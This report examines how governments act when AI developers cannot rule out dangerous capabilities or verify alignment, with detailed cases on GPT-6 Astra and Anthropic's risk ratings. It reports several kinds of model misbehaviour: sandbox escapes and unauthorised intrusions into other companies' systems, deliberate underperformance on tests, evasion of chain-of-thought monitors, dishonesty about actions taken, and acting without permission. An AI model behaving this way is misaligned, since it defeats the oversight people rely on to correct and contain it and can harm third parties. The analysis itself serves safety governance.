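# Recognising an unverified AI model and acting on it: what governments do when developers admit uncertainty

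## What it means to recognise an unverified model and to act on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. It writes text and code, answers expert questions and increasingly carries out long computer tasks by itself. A small number of companies build such models, test them for dangerous abilities and decide when to release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, records that several of these companies released new models in 2025 although their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies added safeguards and published their doubts, and governments have usually let the releases go ahead. Officials may not detect the problem, may lack the legal power to act on it, or may have the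 power but not want to use it.

### How a model gets from training to release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and outside customers get it last. The model must pass a safety review before employees get it and another before customers do. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers.

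The most important tests here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model is near a level of ability that would make severe harm possible. Testers may give the model tasks an attacker would have to complete, or measure how well people do a difficult task with its help. They can rarely test the harm itself. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, nobody can check whether an amateur with an AI model could build a bioweapon, so testers check something like whether the model helps with a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A good score doesn't show whether the model would get the amateur through the laboratory work.

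Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Each developer's own policy, called a safety framework, determines what it must do about the results by stating which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires more safeguards. OpenAI uses two. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*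 (2026).

Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and the consequences they attach to a threshold vary. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework rules out release at its "high" level, while Amazon's allows public deployment with appropriate mitigations. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of this information, and OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with those rules. But the developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found no established mechanism for validating that judgement before release.

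### Safe enough, dangerous, or unresolved

After testing, the evidence about a model can be in one of three states.

A developer may show that its model is safe enough. The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify such claims, explains that this argument needs a large safety margin. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even for GPT-2 it is hard to rule out that somebody will later add tools or software that make the released model more capable than it was in testing. The margin shrinks as models improve, so the argument is weaker for more capable models, where people most want to use it.

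The evidence may instead show that the model is dangerous, meaning that it has an ability past the threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to the company, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI still released it to a small group of vetted customers. Even when evidence shows that a model has a dangerous ability, a developer can argue that tight access makes a release acceptable.

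A model is unverified when the evidence establishes neither that its risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, called this state a "zone of ambiguity" in a post on version 3.0 of its safety framework. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.

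When a developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has learned that a safety argument that worked for earlier models has stopped working. Anthropic's internal term for the test score past which this happens is a "yellow line", according to an employee's comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Crossing that line is an observable event, so treating the model like one that nobody has tested discards what the testers found. In August 2026 OpenAI published such a finding when it wrote of its coming model Astra that it "cannot rule out the critical capability level" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This was an admission of a rule-out failure, and it leaves open whether Astra is above the threshold.

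The limits of testing also give reason to expect many unresolved cases. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not know how to draw out the ability. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

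Researchers disagree about how reassuring it is when a model fails a dangerous-capability test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's view that a model which fails such a test is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart trust failures much less. The two views are closer than they seem once one considers how badly the model failed. A model that makes no progress on any component of a task is probably incapable of the whole, but one that narrowly fails could pass with better software, as GPT-4 Turbo's result suggests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, takes the cautious view, saying in a statement quoted in the same review that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

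### Why doubts about misuse and doubts about alignment differ

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a model for a harmful purpose. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A developer can be uncertain about either, but the two kinds of uncertainty differ.

For misuse, there is at least a clear standard, which is that testers must be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. Testers can give themselves an advantage, for instance by testing a version without safety training or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, though they do not believe current tests achieve it. The advantage also disappears if an attacker steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). More testing takes time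 and money, but it can reduce the uncertainty and sometimes settle the question.

Alignment has no such bar, because it depends on what the model would do with its abilities in situations the testers have not tried. A model that recognises a test may also perform badly on purpose or behave well only while being tested. Testers can set traps that give a model a chance to do harm apparently unobserved. A model that does the harm is shown to be misaligned, but one that does not may be aligned or may have noticed the trap, and Barnett and Thiergart see no existing method that would distinguish the two.

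Misuse and misalignment also differ in when they can cause harm. People outside the company can generally misuse a model only once they have access to it, so a decision at release comes early enough unless somebody steals the model first. A misaligned model could do damage earlier, during training or internal use. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A government that could only veto releases could not have prevented this, because no release was involved.

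### From a test to a halted release

Six things have to happen before a government stops a model because of a doubt about it: somebody tests the model, the developer discloses the result, an official recognises what it means, the law gives that official or a colleague authority to act, somebody decides to use that authority, and somebody enforces the decision.

A failure at the testing stage is the hardest to notice from outside, because the system card reports no concern when testers look for the wrong ability or fail to draw out the right one.

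Disclosure fails when a developer withholds what it knows or releases it late. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. In November Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some unreleased models could ever be safe to release, and that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. That account, summarised in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, rests on unnamed sources and deserves some caution, but it concerns models that have no public system card yet.

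An official recognises an unverified model when they judge, with justification, that it is unverified. Justifying that judgement is difficult. An official who reads that a developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold may not be able to tell whether this is a serious doubt or a routine phrase. The developer knows what data it used, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, and Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models.

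An official who understands that a model is unverified still needs legal authority to delay, restrict or withdraw it. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that the government had no specific power to block deployment. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Existing powers can also be too narrow. A statute that lets a regulator act only against models shown to be dangerous does not cover an unverified model.

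The decision to act on an unverified model depends on will. President Trump has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But in June 2026 his administration had forced two released Anthropic models offline with export controls, an episode Zvi Mowshowitz covered in his newsletter *AI #173*, so general statements are a poor guide to what an official will do in a given case. Companies also make such decisions voluntarily. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in November. Announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the state to block models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety,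 as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

Enforcement can fail even when governments and developers agree to act. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee that they would act on warnings from the intelligence services or UK AISI, and Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if there were convincing evidence of danger. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, both added that other firms host some of their models on infrastructure the developers do not fully control. Developers cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

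### The argument that detection is not the problem

The public admissions suggest a short argument:

1. Developers disclose that they could not verify a model.
2. Officials can read the disclosure.
3. Governments do not block the release.
4. So the obstacle is a lack of authority or a lack of will, and not a failure of detection.

The argument is plausible, but its premises are weaker than they look. If it is right, spending more on testing will not change what governments do.

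Developers disclose uncertainty selectively, as with Google's delay over the Gemini incident, and the models that worry insiders most may be ones the public has not heard of. The premise that developers admit uncertainty is true of the doubts they choose to publish, but nobody outside a company can tell what share of its doubts those are.

Officials can read the disclosure, but that is not enough for recognition. They must also judge the doubt it describes, and even the developer may be unable to turn that doubt into a case that would persuade anyone else. Anthropic says its own internal uncertainty makes for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. An official who reads such an admission and does nothing might lack will, or she might reasonably think that she has been told very little.

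The conclusion also does not necessarily follow. A government that does not intervene in a release may have understood the doubt, examined the safeguards and found them adequate. In that case no obstacle prevented it from acting, even if some people dislike its decision.

### Finding the binding constraint

One way to compare the explanations is to imagine supplying each missing element on its own and ask if that would change whether a government delays, restricts or withdraws the model. An element that would is a binding constraint. This comparison does not cover whether the government's action makes anyone safer.

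The developer of Larch, an invented model, asks forty students to plan a difficult piece of laboratory work, half of them with Larch's help. The students with Larch do somewhat better, but the groups are so small that the true effect could be negligible or large. In the system card, the developer says it cannot rule out that Larch has reached its biology threshold. An official reads the card but has no access to the raw results. Her minister would gladly hold back any model whose developer cannot rule out that it has reached such a threshold, but no law allows him to delay a release.

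If the official had the raw data and a team of biologists but nothing else changed, they would confirm that the trial is inconclusive, the minister would still have no power to act, and Larch would go on sale. If instead the official had no biologists but a law permitted a ninety-day hold after a rule-out failure, the system card would be enough for the minister to sign the order, and Larch's release would be delayed. The lack of legal authority was therefore what prevented a hold, even though the official's information was poor throughout.

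Now suppose the minister is less willing to act. He fears that the developer will move abroad, and he would act only on proof of danger. The new law alone would achieve nothing, because he would not use it. A change of heart alone would achieve little more, because without the law he can only make a request, which the developer may refuse. Authority and will are both missing. Supplying only one would leave the outcome unchanged, so neither is the binding constraint by itself.

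The case is harder to classify when the law exists but the minister still wants proof. Larch would wait if he lowered his standard, so will is a binding constraint. Suppose, though, that a trial with four hundred students would show a large and unmistakable effect. That evidence would make him sign without lowering his standard, so detection binds too, even though the admission was already public. If the larger trial would be as unclear as the small one, only will binds. Which of these is true depends on whether more testing can resolve the doubt. It sometimes can for misuse, but for alignment no current test could give the minister the proof of safety that would settle the matter, and a test could give him proof of danger only if the model misbehaved while being observed.

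## What developers mean when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability

When tests no longer show that a model is too weak to cause severe harm, its developer usually treats the model as if it had crossed the capability threshold, even though nobody has shown that it has. Companies report this decision by saying they "cannot rule out" the capability.

Anthropic's rule of May 2025 was unusually explicit in requiring stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. The relevant threshold that month was CBRN-3, which covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stronger protections were AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

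Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with them on and kept the option of removing them if further tests put the model below the threshold.

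Anthropic had set a default for unclear cases in advance, but OpenAI's framework leaves each one to its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment". The group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and as a precaution it has often classified models as having crossed one.

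### Why the tests stop giving an answer

Testers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that testers no longer learn much from the results. This happened with the quick biology tests that left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity".

The biology results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how this works. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's hypothesis is that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, so it uses four sets of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

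| Test | Expert score used as the threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated and may retire them. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and added that laboratory studies with real people might still change that classification.

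Elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, creates a second difficulty. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and Astra refused many of those on tacit knowledge. Astra scores 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. Its real ability is somewhere between those scores, so it could be above or below the threshold, which is the expert level of 80%. OpenAI takes the cautious option and counts refusals as right, but this means that Astra's classification depends on a scoring convention.

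Tests can also overstate ability. In one of the protein tests that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true".

Third, testers often lack the right human comparison. The High threshold is about what novices can do with a model that they could not do without it. OpenAI instead uses question sets to compare the model with experts answering on paper, and the expert groups are small (36 virologists for one test, 19 PhD scientists for another, 12 for a third). Only a trial with novices would directly measure how much the model helps them.

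The comparison is weaker still for the Critical threshold in biology, which covers models that can help experts with novel threats or do the full engineering work by themselves. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below the bar of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits the bar was difficult to set. Nobody knows whether a scientist able to design a new pathogen would score 0.60, so Astra's lower score is only modest evidence that it could not help such a scientist. Astra stayed below the bar on all four current tests, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology.

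Better trials could reduce some of this uncertainty, but Anthropic observed in the Opus 4 report that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. By then the model is often ready to sell. Classifying it above the threshold as a precaution is safer than releasing it with ordinary safeguards and faster than waiting for an answer.

### The admissions so far

OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High. The table lists Anthropic's first such decision and OpenAI's later ones. It includes the September finding that Astra had reached Critical, because that finding resolved the uncertainty admitted in August.

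| Model and date | Developer's wording | Threshold | Safeguards | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | CBRN-3 | Filters for biological-weapons content, over 100 security controls | Released under ASL-3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "treated as High capability" | High, cybersecurity | Refusal training, classifiers, detection of abusive accounts | Released |
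| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Critical, cybersecurity | Isolated test environments, encrypted weights, monitoring of all agentic use | Not yet released, some internal work paused |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Critical, cybersecurity | Stronger refusal training, monitors for misuse and unauthorised actions | Rollout from 3 September, advanced cyber functions restricted |
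| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI: "precautionarily treated as High" | High, biology | Refusal training, two-stage monitoring of conversations | Released the same day |

All four models reached customers. The classifications changed the safeguards around each model and, for Astra, the release timing and what most users could do with it.

### How OpenAI classified and released Astra

OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry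 out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework doesn't spell out. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

In early August 2026, Astra performed well enough in internal tests that OpenAI could no longer place it below Critical. The company reached this conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

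OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting as late as 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks that summer, but it attributes that pause mainly to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the admission about Astra does not explain the whole slowdown.

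Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. On a generous reading, the halt applies only until the company has specified its safeguards, and OpenAI announced new controls the same day it published its doubt about Astra. It had also not yet found that Astra was Critical. A stricter reader would object that a company can always meet a standard it writes after the model exists. The expected update to the framework is a clearer problem. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Axios noted that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which stated two weeks later that Astra had reached Critical, mentions no finished revision.

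The evidence behind that statement was much more direct than the evidence from the biology tests. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of the answers. The company therefore built a new test set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

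OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any advice. It broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked it to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

A tester can safely carry out much of a cyberattack in a laboratory and see whether it works, but nobody can do that with a biological weapon. This is probably why the doubt about Astra's hacking ability became a finding in 25 days, while its biology rating is still a precaution.

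Even so, the finding required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's experts describe success against two. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and the successful attacks affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI gave the Critical rating when a strict reader could have withheld it, which is evidence that it was cautious in this case.

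The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first admission. Ordinary customers got Astra with the full cyber safeguards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described that version as limited to defensive work such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked. OpenAI first gave access for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

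On tests that require a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests.

### Doubts about a model and doubts about its safeguards

A developer that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can assume that it is and add protections. The doubt then matters much less, provided that the protections work. If the assumption turns out to be wrong, the developer loses some money and annoys some customers.

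A developer that doubts its safeguards has no comparable option. The cautious assumption would be that they fail, and OpenAI's framework doesn't allow the release of a High or Critical model whose safeguards don't reduce the risk enough. The developer has to delay the model, restrict it or decide that the remaining doubt is acceptable.

Anthropic expressed a mild doubt of this kind when it launched Opus 4, saying it expected the first version of its ASL-3 filters to be imperfect. These filters are separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's testers had already found a few potentially effective ones and fixed the weaknesses they exposed, and the company released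 the model with a bounty for anyone who found more.

The results for Astra were mixed. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up its refusals. Four private firms tried to break the whole system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Like capability tests, these tests are limited by the testers' skill, and a later attacker may find jailbreaks they missed.

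OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, contains a more serious doubt. Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers instruct it to, and it can deliberately underperform on a test without detection. Those monitors are among the safeguards against Astra acting on its own. Undetected underperformance also makes low test scores somewhat less reassuring, although OpenAI saw the behaviour largely when it told the model to do so.

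After a precautionary classification, an official can ask which safeguards the developer added, but after an admission of doubt about the safeguards, she needs to know how much doubt the developer accepted and why. OpenAI's framework requires reviewers to be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, criticised the 2025 version for being very unclear about what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. The doubt that Business Standard reported among employees is also about safeguards, specifically whether existing ones can contain their companies' unreleased models.

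### Does the phrase fit almost any model?

A sceptic could say that an admission like the one about Astra conveys almost no information. If "cannot rule out" is true even of GPT-2, officials would be right to ignore the admission.

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, "cannot rule out" means that a model is too close to the threshold, by the developer's own tests, for the usual argument for ruling a capability out to work. Logically the phrase could apply to any model, but the companies use it more selectively. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, which it compared with Opus 4, did not approach the thresholds of concern. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical in cybersecurity, and placed Astra below even High for the ability to speed up AI research. The August admission about Astra was followed by a positive finding within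 a month, but that is only one case.

A better-founded worry is that developers decide for themselves how close to a threshold is too close. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research ability, but added a caveat about how confidently anyone could rule that out. Nine months earlier, it had applied stricter protections to Opus 4 because of doubt about a different threshold. Developers may also say "cannot rule out" too rarely, because they can be too relaxed about models they rate below the top level. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in with a second model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. The break-in may not have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it shows that a model rated below that level can do real damage when it runs without its production safeguards.

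Defenders of the frameworks also reply that the phrase commits the company to something. For Opus 4, it triggered the filters and the security controls. For Astra, it halted work the company wanted to do and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A company would be unlikely to accept such burdens if the phrase applied to everything.

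This reply is strong for the thresholds that developers had prepared for and weaker for the ones above them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it said the model did not need ASL-4, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company's current policy contained no public definition of that level. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders still had no published standard against which to check Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.

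## Admissions that alignment cannot be verified, and rules written for misuse

Anthropic could have closed that gap by publishing a definition of ASL-4, but a definition would not be enough for alignment. Testers can sometimes show that a model is too weak to do harm. To certify that it is aligned, they would have to show that it won't do the harm it is capable of, even in situations nobody has thought to test.

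### Why passing an alignment test proves so little

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 simulated office tasks, each with an opportunity to break a rule, and it never breaks one. If those tasks were a random sample of its future work, the developer could be 95% confident that the model breaks rules in fewer than about 0.3% of tasks. That allows up to about 3,000 violations in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, and there is good evidence against that assumption.

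In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

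The researchers could see this because the model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before acting. Developers rely heavily on these texts to catch misbehaviour. But a chain of thought is itself model output, and nothing guarantees that it contains the reasoning that determined the action. In mid-2025, researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist, called monitoring chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, as Gizmodo noted when Astra came out.

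Testing models one at a time can also miss how they behave in groups. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the size of a group can change how interacting AI agents behave.

A failed alignment test can still be informative. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026, did worse than its predecessor in two respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes her interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. If a retrained version passes, the result will be harder to interpret. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that training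 a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

### OpenAI's concessions about Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as also finding a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. It also has more control over what its reasoning contains, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

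These findings are hard to interpret together because a flag shows only that a monitor noticed something. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but revealed half as much in its reasoning, a monitor that read only the reasoning would also raise half as many flags. This is probably not the main reason for the drop in flags, because OpenAI's monitors also see the model's actions, and Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. But the published figures are not enough to work out how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from misbehaviour being harder to detect.

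OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra evaded monitors largely when testers told it to. The company also saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is some reassurance, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not be inclined to. But developers read the chain of thought partly to learn a model's inclinations, and the better a model controls that text, the more they have to rely on tests the model may recognise.

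Some of the lost visibility may come from Astra's design. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

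On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

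The guidelines would have developers set levels at which work must stop and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. A government that wanted a safety case for a release therefore could not simply adopt them.

By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It still wrote that in the research phase "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", which is why it depends so heavily on isolating models during that phase. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI expects alignment and system-level controls to matter more. This is uncomfortable because the company will be relying more on alignment, the property it finds hardest to verify, when the model can affect the most people.

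### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the risk that misaligned models will contribute to a catastrophe. The first rating in the table comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and covers the company's models of summer 2025.

| Date | Models | Rating | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, "but not fully negligible" | First trial of such a report |
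| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Much more capable and used with more autonomy |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low | No new concerning alignment properties |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | More uncertainty after recent incidents |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low | Same assessment as in August |

Anthropic made the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and repeated it in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a later search found a fourth incident, from January. UK AISI reported a further case on 4 August. According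 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. The models ran without their cyber safeguards in all these evaluations.

With only a handful of incidents in so many transcripts, a test with a thousand scenarios would probably find none, even if the model behaved identically in both settings. Incidents were also rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

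*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 has the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated alignment audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Yet the *System Card* (2026) gives it a worse risk rating than Opus 5 had two months earlier. The results can differ because the audit measures how a model behaves in simulations, while the rating also depends on how far Anthropic trusts its evidence. Anthropic trusted that evidence less after the incidents. An official who looked only at the audit scores would conclude that the models were getting steadily safer.

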